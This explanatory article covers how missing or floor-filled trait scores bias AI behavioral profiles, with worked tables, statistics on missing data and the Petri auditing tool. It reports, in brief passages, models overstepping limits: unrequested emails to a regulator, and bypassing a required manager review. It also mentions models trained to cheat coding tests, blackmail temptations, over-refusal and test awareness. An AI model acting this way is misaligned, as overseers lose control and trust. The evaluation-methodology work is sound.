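# Missing trait scores in AI behavioral profiles

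## Trait profiles and the kinds of missing score

A behavioral profile gives an AI model a score for each of several traits, which are behavioral tendencies such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Developers include these scores in the system cards they publish with new models, and outside evaluators use them to compare models from different companies. Some evaluators also combine the scores into a single number, called a composite.

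The data come from scenarios, which are test situations in which an evaluator runs the model and records what it does. A scenario can be one question or a long simulated job with tools, files and an impatient user. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, works from short written briefs. One AI model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, the model under test responds, and another AI model acts as a judge, scoring the transcript on several traits. For some traits, a fixed rule, such as counting declined requests, can replace the judge.

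Trait scores come on different scales. Petri's judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 10. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri to study how closely simulated tests resemble real use. They averaged two judges' scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges grade two small models that they had trained to coach dental hygiene students. Six of their seven metrics ran from 0 to 1 in five steps, with higher meaning better. The seventh, hallucination, was a yes-or-no flag with higher meaning worse. Before combining such scores into a composite, an evaluator has to make all the scales run in the same direction.

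Then come two rounds of averaging. Write y(m, t, s) for the score of model m on trait t in scenario s, and suppose there are S scenarios and T traits. The profile entry for a trait is the mean over scenarios, and the composite is the mean over traits:

entry(m, t) = [y(m, t, 1) + … + y(m, t, S)] / S

composite(m) = [entry(m, 1) + … + entry(m, T)] / T

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) defines the same two-stage mean for language benchmarks, with test questions in place of scenarios and tasks in place of traits. It describes averaging as the default among practitioners. Both formulas require every score y, but in practice many are missing.

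### The score table

The scores for one trait form a table with a row for each model and a column for each scenario. Each cell holds one score or is empty, and coverage is the share of a row's cells that hold a score. A whole profile has one such table for each trait.

The table below, which is used throughout, gives sycophancy scores for three invented models in four invented scenarios. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher meaning more sycophantic. In S1, a user might want a sum checked, while in S4 a user might be in tears over a rejected manuscript. Parentheses mark true scores that the evaluator does not have.

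| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | True mean | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 3 of 4 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 7 | (9) | 6 | 3 of 4 |
| C | 1 | (3) | (5) | 7 | 4 | 2 of 4 |

Every model scores two points higher on sycophancy in each scenario than in the one before. In every scenario, B scores one point above A, and C scores one point below A, so the correct order from least to most sycophantic is C, A, B. Real scores are never this regular, but because the table has no noise, any wrong answer in later sections has to come from how an evaluator handles the four missing scores.

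### Why a cell is empty

Sometimes a score is missing because the scenario is unrelated to the trait. For example, a request to repair a broken script can show whether a model misreports its own work, but it gives the model little opportunity to flatter the user. An evaluator who built the scenario to test for misreporting will therefore have no sycophancy score to enter.

In other cases, the scenario was supposed to give the model a chance to show the trait but didn't. Ahlqvist and colleagues found this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In their ordinary audits, much of the model's score for "concerning" behavior came from drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when an audit combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach. More realistic versions of the audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its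 objections through internal channels instead. The judge still scored those transcripts, so the table shows a lower score where a reader might expect a missing one.

The model itself may refuse or return something that nobody can score. The sycophancy prompt in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the judge to write REFUSAL, rather than a number from 0 to 100, when the model refuses. Evaluators have some choice in how to handle unusable answers. One of the two coaching models that DeShong and colleagues tested hit its length limit in 35 of 600 answers, nearly always because it went on to add repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. The researchers let the judges score those answers unchanged, so they left no missing scores.

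Judges can also fail to score good answers. Each judge in the dental study was supposed to give 8,400 scores, seven for each of 1,200 answers. Gemma-4-31B-it left 137 of them blank, Qwen3.8-27B left 54 and Granite-4.2-30B left 7, while the two commercial judges left none. When the team reran the missing items, the same scores were blank again, so the team attributed the gaps to how the judges handled the answers rather than to skipped work. In the Petri study, judges occasionally declined to score a transcript.

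Many more scores are missing because of cost or limited access. Ahlqvist and colleagues had 149 usable briefs but ran their most expensive series of experiments on only 50. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) describes a run of 18 models on 61,498 prompts in which 47,521 scores (4.29 percent) were missing, partly because some model versions were unavailable.

Finally, a score may exist but be unpublished. People who assemble profiles from other people's reports constantly run into this problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) tabulates capability, sycophancy and other indicators for a set of well-known models, and 13 of its 70 underlying cells are estimates.

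Missing scores make models harder to compare when the gaps differ between models. If a scenario does not measure sycophancy, or if the evaluator drops it for every model to save money, the models' averages still cover the same remaining scenarios. They stay comparable, though they describe a narrower range of situations. Refusals, judge failures and unpublished results tend to affect some models more than others, which leaves the averages covering different scenarios. In the dental study, all 35 cut-off answers came from one student model, Qwen3-8B. The judge Qwen3.8-27B failed to score instruction following 25 times, and 19 of those failures were on that student's answers. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that collections of published benchmark results are most complete for popular models on popular benchmarks. In the running example, every scenario has a score for at least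 one model, and no two models lack the same scenarios.

### Recording the reason

The tool beam ranks methods from benchmark results. In its documentation, *Missing data in benchmark scores* explains that a gap may come from a crash, a timeout, an input the method does not accept or a run that nobody made, and that only the person who ran the benchmark knows which. The reason is lost unless that person writes it down.

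Survey organizations have long distinguished between kinds of missing answers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a large international survey of teachers, and its *Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) 2024 User Guide* (2026) assigns separate codes to separate kinds of blank. The right-hand column below adds the nearest equivalent in an AI evaluation.

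| Code | In the teacher survey | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 8, not administered | The teacher never received the question | The scenario does not measure the trait, or the evaluator skipped the run |
| 9, omitted or invalid | The teacher received the question and left it blank or gave an unusable answer | The model refused or gave an unusable answer |
| 7, not reached | The blank belongs to a run of blanks at the end of the knowledge test | The run hit its turn limit before the decisive moment |
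| 6, logically not applicable | An earlier answer ruled the question out | The occasion for the trait never arose |

An evaluator needs codes for judge failure and unpublished results that a teacher survey does not, because no judge scores the teachers' answers and the survey office does not depend on others to publish them. The codes also have to lie outside the scale. On a sycophancy scale from 0 to 10, 8 is a real score, so it can't also mean that a score is missing. The OECD uses 98 or 998 for variables with more digits.

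*Perceived school-wide teacher-student relations and teacher job satisfaction* (Qian, Yan and Wang, 2026) used data from 4,078 teachers in Shanghai, each of whom had received one of three forms of the questionnaire. Only one form contained all four scales the researchers wanted to relate. Without codes for the missing scores, two thirds of the teachers would seem to have given incomplete answers. In fact, 2,719 had never received all the questions. Of the 1,359 who had, the researchers lost only 21 to missing scale scores or incomplete background information.

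The guide also warns that an analyst who drops cases where a question did not apply may describe a smaller population than intended. Similarly, an evaluator who averages deception scores only over runs in which the model had something to hide measures the rate of deception among those runs, not across all runs.

### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

How these reasons affect an average depends on whether a cell being empty is related to the scores. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps, and statisticians still classify missing data broadly according to his answer. The definitions concern the probability of a particular pattern of full and empty cells.

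Scores are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if that probability does not depend on any score, seen or unseen. The 50 briefs in the Petri study fit the definition, because the researchers drew them at random from the 149. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a model that returns nothing because the evaluator has exceeded a rate limit.

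Scores are *missing at random* (MAR) if, given the scores the evaluator has, the probability that a score is missing does not depend on the missing scores. Suppose an evaluator runs a cheap sycophancy scenario on every model and an expensive one only on models that score 5 or more on the cheap one. The missing expensive scores are MAR because the cheap scores, which the evaluator has, fully determine which ones are missing. They are not random in the everyday sense, since most of them would have been low.

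Scores are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the probability that a score is missing depends on its value, even after accounting for all the observed data. This happens when a developer publishes a sycophancy result only if it looks good, or when a judge refuses to score the worst transcripts. To simulate this, Qu and colleagues picked some test questions at random and deleted every wrong answer to them.

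Writers don't always use these terms as defined here. Rubin's paper did not contain the term MCAR, but used the phrase "observed at random". Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that later writers use MAR in two senses. Rubin's condition covers only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, whose probability must be "the same for all possible values of the missing data". Most other authors require this of every pattern that could have occurred. If a lottery decides which scores are missing, both conditions hold. A table with no gaps always meets Rubin's condition, but it fails the stricter one if a high score would have gone missing had there been one.

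Recorded facts other than scores also cause some confusion. In the dental study, Gemma's blanks clustered in longer prompts. If length alone explains them, an evaluator can adjust for it, since the length of every prompt is known. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* would classify such blanks as MAR, by analogy with a weighing scale that fails more often on soft surfaces when the surface has been recorded. Under the definitions in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008), they can count as MCAR given the recorded facts.

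A more serious problem is that the same event can be given two labels. Qu and colleagues list safety refusals alongside rate limits as failures with an external cause, which they class as missing completely at random (MCAR). But they motivate their simulation of scores missing not at random (MNAR) with test items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms. MNAR is the safer label for a behavioral profile, because refusing is itself a behavior. Either label is an assumption about why a score is missing, made by the researcher before looking at any scores.

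### Why the scores cannot settle it

Evaluators can find evidence against MCAR in their own tables. DeShong and colleagues saw that missing scores were concentrated in particular judges and metrics, and concluded that they were not random. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, 181 of which lacked complete results. Kearns found no relation between the gaps and model size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models. The check was sensible, but it could only compare the gaps with recorded data, so it could not show whether the missing scores would have been unusually low.

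Molenberghs and colleagues proved that this limit is general. Any statistical model in which the gaps depend on unseen scores, once fitted to the data, splits into three factors: how often each pattern of gaps occurs, how the visible scores are distributed within each pattern, and how the unseen scores are distributed given the visible ones and the pattern. The data provide evidence about only the first two. One can therefore replace the third with the one that MAR implies, in which the unseen scores relate to the visible ones in the same way whatever the pattern of gaps. The resulting MAR model fits the visible data exactly as well as the original and differs only in what it implies about the unseen scores.

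Model A's score in S1 may be missing because a server crashed, and it would have been 2, in keeping with the two-point steps elsewhere in the table. Or A may have flattered the user so grossly that the judge produced unusable output, and the score would have been 9. The eight filled cells are the same in either case. The missing score in this example is 2 by construction, but an evaluator who had only those eight numbers would need evidence from outside the table, such as a server log, a second run or the transcript, to choose between the two explanations.

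### What the average is meant to estimate

A method for handling missing scores can be judged only against the quantity it is meant to estimate, and evaluators do not always state that quantity. Three such quantities come up often.

The narrowest quantity is the mean over a fixed set of scenarios, which does not cover behavior in any other scenario. In the running example this is the mean over S1 to S4, so the correct answers are 5 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. A complete table gives this quantity exactly, apart from noise in the model's behavior and the judge's scoring.

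Many readers of a profile want the mean over a wider population of situations, such as everything users will bring to the model next year. Even a complete table is only a sample of that population, so the way the evaluator chose the scenarios matters as much as the gaps do. If 70% of real conversations resembled S1 and 10% resembled each of S2, S3 and S4, A's mean would be 3.2 instead of 5, B's would be 4.2 and C's would be 2.2. In the Petri study, the 50 randomly drawn briefs fairly represent the full set of 149, but the researchers had reached the 149 by removing 32 of an original 181 for reasons such as content filters, and no one drew the 181 at random from real use. The arithmetic above fits a finding by Petri's developers, cited in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), that absolute scores shift with the mix of scenarios while comparisons between models remain informative.

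The most abstract target is a latent trait level, which affects the scores but can't be observed directly. Qu and colleagues use a standard version for right-or-wrong questions, in which the chance of a correct answer rises with aθ + b, where θ is the model's ability, b is the easiness of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The running example has a simpler structure of the same family. Each score is the sum of a scenario level (2, 4, 6 or 8) and a model level (0 for A, +1 for B and −1 for C). If the evaluator swapped S4 for a milder scenario, each model's mean over the set would drop, but its level would stay the same. The model levels only locate the models relative to one another, because adding 5 to all three and subtracting 5 from every scenario level would produce the same table.

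## Counting an unmeasured trait as zero

The quickest way to complete a score table is zero imputation, which means entering zero, or the lowest point of the scale, in every empty cell and then averaging as usual. Evaluators can also do this by accident. If they add up a model's sycophancy scores and divide by the number of scenarios in the suite, instead of the number that produced a score, they count every gap as zero. Asking a judge to score every trait in every transcript can have much the same effect, because a judge who finds nothing relevant to a trait has little choice but to give the lowest score.

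### The error on one trait

Let p be a model's coverage on a trait, and let f be the floor, meaning the lowest score the scale allows. Out of S scenarios, pS contribute real scores and the other (1 − p)S contribute f each. Dividing the total by S gives

filled mean = p × observed mean + (1 − p) × f

The true mean follows the same formula, with the average of the unseen scores in place of f. Subtracting it leaves the error:

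filled mean − true mean = −(1 − p) × (average unseen score − f)

Zero is the lowest possible score, so counting missing scores as zero never makes the mean too high. The mean is correct if every missing score would have been zero, and too low otherwise. Adding scenarios does not fix this: if half the scores are missing and would have averaged 6, the mean is 3 points too low whether the suite has 4 scenarios or 4,000.

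In the running example the floor is 0, and the formula gives these results:

| Model | Coverage | Observed mean | Filled mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 5 | 3.75 | 6 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

B is the most sycophantic of the three, but A now appears to be. A is missing its lowest score (2) and B its highest (9), so their observed means were already in the wrong order before the zeros were added. Because A and B have the same coverage, zero filling multiplies both means by three quarters, which keeps their order and shrinks the gap between them. If both models had missed S4 instead, their filled means would be 3 and 3.75, in the right order but with a gap of 0.75 instead of 1.

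When models have unequal coverage, entering zeros for missing scores can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose the evaluator has complete scores for A and C but has scored B only in S1 and S4. B's two scores, 3 and 9, average 6, its true mean. Entering zeros for S2 and S3 lowers B's mean to 3, below A's 5 and C's 4, so the most sycophantic model looks like the least. On a scale that starts at 0, B falls behind A when B's coverage is below five sixths of A's, because A's mean is five sixths of B's.

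On a scale from 1 to 10, counting an unmeasured trait as zero would mean entering 1, because 0 is lower than any score a judge can give. Ahlqvist and colleagues rescaled scores with (x − 1)/9, which turns 1 into 0.

Counting an unmeasured trait as zero makes a model look better on harmful traits, such as deception, and worse on desirable ones, such as admitting uncertainty. A developer could therefore improve a model's deception score by measuring deception less often. A composite usually mixes both kinds of trait, so it matters whether the evaluator fills the gaps before or after reversing any scores. Suppose an evaluator converts honesty scores into dishonesty scores by subtracting them from 10. If they fill the gaps with zero before converting, each missing score becomes a 10 for dishonesty, the worst possible, but if they fill them afterwards, it becomes a 0, the best possible.

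### Random deletion in risk assessment

Researchers who study criminal risk assessment have tested this method on real scores. Their scales add up items such as past offenses or poor impulse control, and assessors often lack the information to score some of them. Summing only the available items is zero imputation, because a missing item adds nothing to the total.

In *The Effect of Missing Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy*, Perley-Robertson, Babchishin and Helmus (2024) used records of men under community supervision in Canada. Officers had rated 4,286 of them on the STABLE-2007, a 13-item scale for the risk of sexual reoffending, and 455 on the SARA-V2, a 20-item scale for the risk of partner violence. Each item is scored 0, 1 or 2, and few item scores were missing. The researchers randomly deleted items from every man's record, starting with up to 10 percent and ending with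 41 to 50 percent. They then computed totals by summing the remaining items, by proration (scaling up the average of the remaining items) and by multiple imputation, which predicts each missing item several times from other data.

At the highest level of deletion, the average summed total fell from 7.5 to 3.8 (49 percent) on the STABLE-2007 and from 16.3 to 8.6 (47 percent) on the SARA-V2. Prorated averages fell by 0.4 and 0.1 points, and averages under multiple imputation also stayed close to their starting values.

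The summed scores still predicted reoffending about as well as before. The researchers measured this with the c-index, which is the chance that, in a pair where at least one man reoffended, the man with the higher score reoffended first. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The index fell from 0.670 to 0.653 for summed STABLE-2007 totals and rose from 0.592 to 0.604 for the SARA-V2. All three methods gave similar results. The researchers suspected this was because every man had lost about the same share of items, which would roughly preserve the ranking.

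A follow-up study therefore made coverage unequal. In *The Effect of Missing Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy*, Perley-Robertson, Pham and Hilton (2025) studied 267 men whose cases had gone to a specialized police service for threat assessment. They used the SARA-V2 and the ODARA, a list of 13 yes-or-no items about partner violence, and deleted items for a random third, two thirds or all of the men. Average summed totals fell by 15 to 48 percent, almost exactly as the formula implies. With 47.3 percent of SARA-V2 items missing, an original average of 23.1 should become 0.527 × 23.1, or 12.2, and the actual average was 12.1.

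The standard deviation, which measures how widely the men's scores spread, also depended on whether coverage was equal. It fell from 5.7 to 3.6 when every man lost 41 to 50 percent of his SARA-V2 items, but rose to 7.2 when only a third of the men did, because those men now had much lower totals than the rest.

Unequal deletion changed the c-index of the summed scores by at most three percentage points, although the researchers had expected it to damage predictions. This is weak reassurance for someone comparing AI models, because the deletions were random and the complete scores, with c-indexes of only about 0.55, had little accuracy to lose. The c-index also averages over a great many pairs of people, while a reader of a behavioral profile wants to compare two or three particular models. In an example of such a comparison from the 2024 paper by Perley-Robertson and colleagues, a man who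 later reoffends has a true score of 20 but is missing half of it, so his total is 10. A man who does not reoffend has a complete score of 10, so the two look equally dangerous.

### Coverage as a hidden weight

A composite score can be wrong even when every model has the same coverage. For example, an evaluator might score two harmful traits, X and Y, from 0 to 10 using ten scenarios, eight that measure X and two that measure Y. In this example, models P and Q have scores in the same cells, and their observed means are assumed to be accurate.

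| Model | Method | X | Y | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Observed means | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Q | Observed means | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| P | Zeros in empty cells | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Q | Zeros in empty cells | 4.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

With equal weights Q is slightly better, but after zero filling P looks much better. Neither trait's own ranking has changed, since P is still lower on X and no lower than Q on Y. The composite changed because zero filling multiplies each trait's mean by its coverage before averaging. For T traits with a floor of 0,

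filled composite = (p₁ × mean₁ + … + p_T × mean_T) / T

X counts four times as much as Y, because 0.8 is four times 0.2, so P's serious problem with Y barely affects the composite. A floor other than 0 adds the same constant to both models' composites and doesn't change their order.

An evaluator might have good reasons to give X four times the weight of Y, for instance if X does more harm, but coverage usually depends on other things, such as how easy it is to write scenarios for a trait. Long simulated jobs that tempt a model to deceive cost more to build and run than short chats that invite flattery, so deception could get a small weight in a composite made this way because it is expensive to test.

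### How Petri scores every trait

According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Petri's *Scorer* page lists 36 default "dimensions", its name for traits. They include blackmail, sycophancy and over-refusal, but also being admirable and being funny. Several describe the audit itself, such as whether the AI auditor failed to set up a proper test. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool now has 38 dimensions and more than 170 built-in scenarios.

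By default, the judge scores each transcript on every dimension, including those the scenario wasn't designed to test, so an audit about methamphetamine synthesis also gets a score for blackmail. The scorer page describes no "not applicable" option and no rule for dimensions irrelevant to a scenario. Its sample instructions for a custom power-seeking dimension define 1 as "no power-seeking", so a judge following them would give 1 to a transcript in which the model had no opportunity to seek power.

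All of these scores go into the averages. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two AI auditors each ran every model through all 181 scenarios, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per model on each dimension. The published averages are on a scale from 0 to 1. *Petri*, an online summary of the tool, describes a similar procedure for Claude Mythos Preview. Three models from different companies scored the transcripts, and Anthropic averaged the scores across all investigations and scorers and reported six dimensions, including sycophancy and deception of users.

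A Petri table can thus have no missing scores and still have the problem that zero imputation creates. The formula applies if p is the share of scenarios that could bring out the behavior. Anthropic calls this share "largely arbitrary". The same release added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Suppose 20 of the earlier 111 could bring out some behavior, and a model averaged 0.5 on those and 0 on the rest. Its overall score would have been 0.09. If none of the 70 new scenarios could bring out the behavior, the score would drop to 0.055 with no change in the model.

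Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends comparing differences between runs instead of absolute scores, and keeping the scoring instructions the same. This works for a single dimension if every model had the same opportunities to show the behavior, since the floor scores then shrink every difference by the same factor. It does not remove the hidden weights from a composite. The guide also recommends discarding or repeating audits in which the auditor failed. Otherwise a broken audit could add a string of 1s to the average and make the model look safer.

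Another option is to remove irrelevant material before averaging. Petri lets users select scenarios by tag, such as "sycophancy". In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tests, and kept 101 of 173 scenarios and 8 of 38 dimensions. They tested whether first training a model on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable would stop the cheating from spreading into wider misconduct. Their composite was the plain average of the eight Petri dimensions and two other tests, which gave the model chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague, respectively.

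Some hidden weighting probably remained. Each run of the two added tests presented the temptation it was meant to measure, while a Petri dimension such as following a harmful system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can only show up in scenarios that contain such a prompt. This weighting could not have reversed the main result. Cheating models that had read the documents scored worse on all ten components than cheating models that had not, so they would score worse overall under any positive weights.

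### The argument for entering zero

There is a reasonable argument for these floor scores. If a model had a chance to flatter a user and did not, it deserves the lowest sycophancy score, and leaving the cell blank would discard a good result. The argument depends on three premises:

1. The scenario gave the model an occasion to show the trait.
2. The lowest score means that the model did not show it.
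3. Every model had the same occasions.

Some traits depend more than others on the scenario giving them an occasion to appear. Many of Petri's dimensions concern things a model does "at its own initiative". A model can flatter someone who only wants a script repaired, so a sycophancy score of 1 in that scenario is at least weak evidence that the model isn't sycophantic. But a model can over-refuse only if it receives a harmless request. Another Petri dimension concerns prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply to push it towards bad behavior. Meridian Labs now leaves prefilling off by default, so no model can fail that test unless prefilling is turned on.

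When Ahlqvist and colleagues made Petri's audits more realistic, they found a clear case in which the ordinary audit gave the model no chance to show a trait. The trait was putting the user's wishes above the system prompt, which is one of Petri's dimensions. In the more realistic version, the system prompt required a manager to review any report to senior staff, and Claude Opus 4.8 skipped the review and emailed a vice president directly. The ordinary version had no such requirement. The researchers write that "there is nothing to violate", so a low score on that version is weak evidence about whether the model respects approval rules.

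An evaluator can check separately whether a trait had an occasion to show. The judge instructions in *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle everyday tasks, allow "N/A" only when the question cannot arise for a transcript, and require a label for hard cases. *PReMISE* (2026) uses an additional AI judge to decide whether a response to a given prompt could succeed or fail on a criterion. Deciding from the prompt instead of the transcript has the advantage that the answer is the same for every model.

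The effect of a zero also depends on how the evaluator combines the scores. In the case study of *ASSERT* (2026), a system for auditing AI products, the researchers generated tests to provoke violations of six criteria related to deception, but the judge scored all ten criteria. They counted a conversation as a violation if it broke any applicable criterion. Adding four criteria with no violations can't lower that rate, though it would have lowered an average.

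Treating the lowest score as absence assumes that somebody looked for the trait and would have noticed it. A judge scoring dozens of dimensions at once may miss things. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared AI judges with a human rater on 65 transcripts, looking for signs that the model knew it was being tested. When Claude Opus 5 scored about forty dimensions in one call, its scores for this dimension averaged 1.02 points below the human's on the 10-point scale. When it scored only this dimension, the difference was 0.15. Such errors are hard for readers to spot because Meridian Labs has the judge justify only scores above 1, so the lowest score comes without a reason whether the judge found nothing or never properly checked.

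Floor scores can also dominate a dataset. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, 94.0 percent of responses had the lowest score on the truthfulness axis. The correlation between that axis and sycophancy was 0.40 overall and 0.53 among responses that showed at least some sycophancy. A mean or correlation over all responses therefore depends heavily on how many prompts were likely to elicit the behavior being scored.

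The absence of any mention of a problem in a file is sometimes good evidence that the person didn't have it. In the 2025 risk-assessment study, Perley-Robertson and colleagues used SARA-V2 scores in which research assistants had entered 0 whenever a man's file contained no sign of a problem. They assumed that professional threat assessors would have written down anything relevant. This is plausible for past assaults, but less so for three mental health items, because the files did not always include mental health reports. The assistants scored the ODARA from the same files under stricter rules, so 1.5 percent of its items were recorded as missing, compared with none for the SARA-V2. Readers of the SARA-V2 data can't tell which zeros were based on evidence.

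Ahlqvist and colleagues made a similar assumption but stated it openly. Their human rater had read only transcripts that at least one AI judge had flagged for test awareness. To compare ordinary and more realistic audits in pairs, they gave every unrated transcript the lowest score, assuming that every clear case had been flagged by at least one judge. In the 52 pairs, the rater had scored 44 ordinary transcripts, which averaged 0.45 on the rescaled 0-to-1 scale, and 21 realistic ones, which averaged 0.14. By the formula, adding the lowest scores reduces these averages to about 0.38 and 0.06. They also published the means without the added scores, and awareness was lower in the realistic audits either way.

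Models can get different occasions to show a trait even when they all run the same scenarios, because an AI auditor adapts to what each model does. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic made temptations less obvious by placing them later in the conversation, among routine material. Several models then scored lower on unprompted initiative, defined as taking drastic steps that nobody requested. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored the temptation. A model that never notices evidence of fraud gets the same low score as one that notices it and responds sensibly.

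Good behavior can also remove the opportunity to observe a trait. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a search for vendors in response to a disguised harmful request, while GPT-5.5 refused for more than twenty turns and never used a tool. GPT-5.5 deserves credit for refusing, but it had no opportunity to misreport what a tool had done, so a low score for misreporting would not show that it reports its work honestly.

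### When zero is correct

Zero is the right score if the evaluator wants to know how often a harm occurs across all interactions. Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations, 50 of which give it a reason to deceive the user, and it does so in 10. That is 1 percent of all conversations and 20 percent of those that gave it a reason. Scoring the other 950 conversations as zero is accurate because they contained no deception. A company estimating how often its customers will encounter deception needs the 1 percent figure, while a researcher studying how the model behaves when it has a reason to deceive needs the 20 percent figure.

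Estimating the 1 percent figure requires conversations that resemble real use, or at least an estimate of how often each type of situation occurs. The share of Petri scenarios that invite deception depends on what its developers chose to write, so an average over all the scenarios estimates neither quantity.

For a desirable trait, zero is correct when the model should have shown it and did not. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), which uses AI to assess how well therapists follow a treatment method, includes this rule in its scoring instructions. A therapist scores 0 for omitting a step that the session called for, but 1 for either carrying out a step or omitting it for a good clinical reason. If every omission counted as zero, the therapist would lose a point for each technique the patient did not need.

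Zero can also be a fair score for a system that fails to run, on a benchmark where failing to run is worse than running badly. The benchmark-ranking tool beam has a setting for this called "worst". It first converts every measure so that higher is better, then enters 0 for each missing score and warns the user. Without the conversion, a model that crashed would get the best score on a sycophancy scale, where lower is better. By default, beam does not rank a table with missing scores until the user chooses how to handle them.

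## Averaging only the scores that exist

Instead of entering zeros for missing scores, an evaluator can average only the scores a model has. This is available-score averaging, which psychometricians call proration or person-mean imputation. It is the default in ordinary spreadsheets, where the averaging function skips blank cells. A model no longer gets a better sycophancy score simply because it faced fewer sycophancy tests, but its average now depends on which tests it faced.

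### What goes into the gaps

Leaving a cell out sounds like making no assumption about it, but the arithmetic is the same as filling it with the model's own mean. Let k be the number of scores a model has out of S scenarios, and let M be their mean. Entering M in each of the S − k empty cells and averaging over all S scenarios gives

[k × M + (S − k) × M] / S = M

In the running example, A's scores of 4, 6 and 8 average 6. Entering 6 for the missing S1 score and averaging over all four scenarios also gives 6. The right-hand columns below compare these implied values with the true scores.

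| Model | Observed mean | True mean | Implied score in each gap | True score in each gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | S1: 6 | S1: 2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | S4: 5 | S4: 9 |
| C | 4 | 4 | S2: 4, S3: 4 | S2: 3, S3: 5 |

As with zeros, A wrongly looks more sycophantic than B. C's mean is correct only because the errors in its two implied scores cancel out.

Composites have an equivalent, called renormalizing the weights. If a trait has no score, the evaluator divides the weighted sum of the other traits by the sum of their weights, which spreads the missing trait's weight over the rest in proportion. This amounts to filling the missing trait with the weighted average of the others. Here are two more invented models, D and E, with three traits on which higher is worse:

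| Model | Deception (weight 0.5) | Sycophancy (0.3) | Over-refusal (0.2) | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, complete | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5.2 |
| E, complete | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| D, no deception score | – | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |

Without a deception score, D's weights become 0.6 for sycophancy and 0.4 for over-refusal, and its composite falls from 5.2 to 2.4. This is equivalent to giving D a deception score of 2.4, when its true score is 8. A model's responses to flattery and harmless requests don't guarantee that it is honest, so the implied value is even less justified here than it is within a single trait.

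Renormalizing does less damage when the same trait is missing for every model. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) scored 18 models on how stiff and repetitive their writing is. Its composite weights exceeding the requested length at 0.35, repeated openings at 0.30, uniform paragraph lengths at 0.20 and stock phrases at 0.15. The paragraph measure needs a human reference, but the human essays and social posts it used had no recoverable paragraph breaks. For those two kinds of writing, *SlopBench* dropped the measure and renormalized, which raised the other weights to about 0.44, 0.38 and 0.19 for all 18 models.

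In workplace chat, a reference existed, but every model scored zero against it, and the measure kept its weight. Each chat score is therefore a fifth lower than it would have been if the measure had been dropped and the remaining weights renormalized. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored 13.5 instead of about 16.9. The order of the models within chat is unaffected, but chat scores can't be compared with essay scores, and chat has less influence on the overall average than its nominal weight of one quarter.

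### Where the bias comes from

Since each score in the running example is a scenario level plus a model level, a model's observed mean is its own level plus the average level of the scenarios in which it has scores. Subtracting one model's mean from another's gives

observed difference = true difference + difference in average scenario level

A has scores in S2, S3 and S4, whose levels (4, 6 and 8) average 6. B has scores in S1, S2 and S3, whose levels (2, 4 and 6) average 4. The true difference (A minus B) is −1 and the difference in average scenario level is +2, so the observed difference is +1. A scores higher than B only because A missed the mildest scenario and B missed the most provoking one. The order of two models reverses whenever the difference in average scenario level has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in magnitude.

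C has scores in S1 and S4, whose levels average 5, the same as the average of all four. If C had scores in S1 and S2 instead, its mean would be 2, and with S3 and S4 it would be 6. Its correct mean of 4 is therefore luck. Even so, C appears 2 points below A when the real gap is 1, and 1 point below B when the real gap is 2.

The error for one model doesn't depend on scores being sums of levels. If p is the model's coverage,

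observed mean − true mean = (1 − p) × (observed mean − average unseen score)

This is the formula for zero imputation with the observed mean in place of the floor. Zeros can only lower a mean, so a reader who knows about them knows the direction of the error. An observed mean can be too high or too low, and a reader who looked only at the averages of the eight scores in the running example could not tell which was true of A's.

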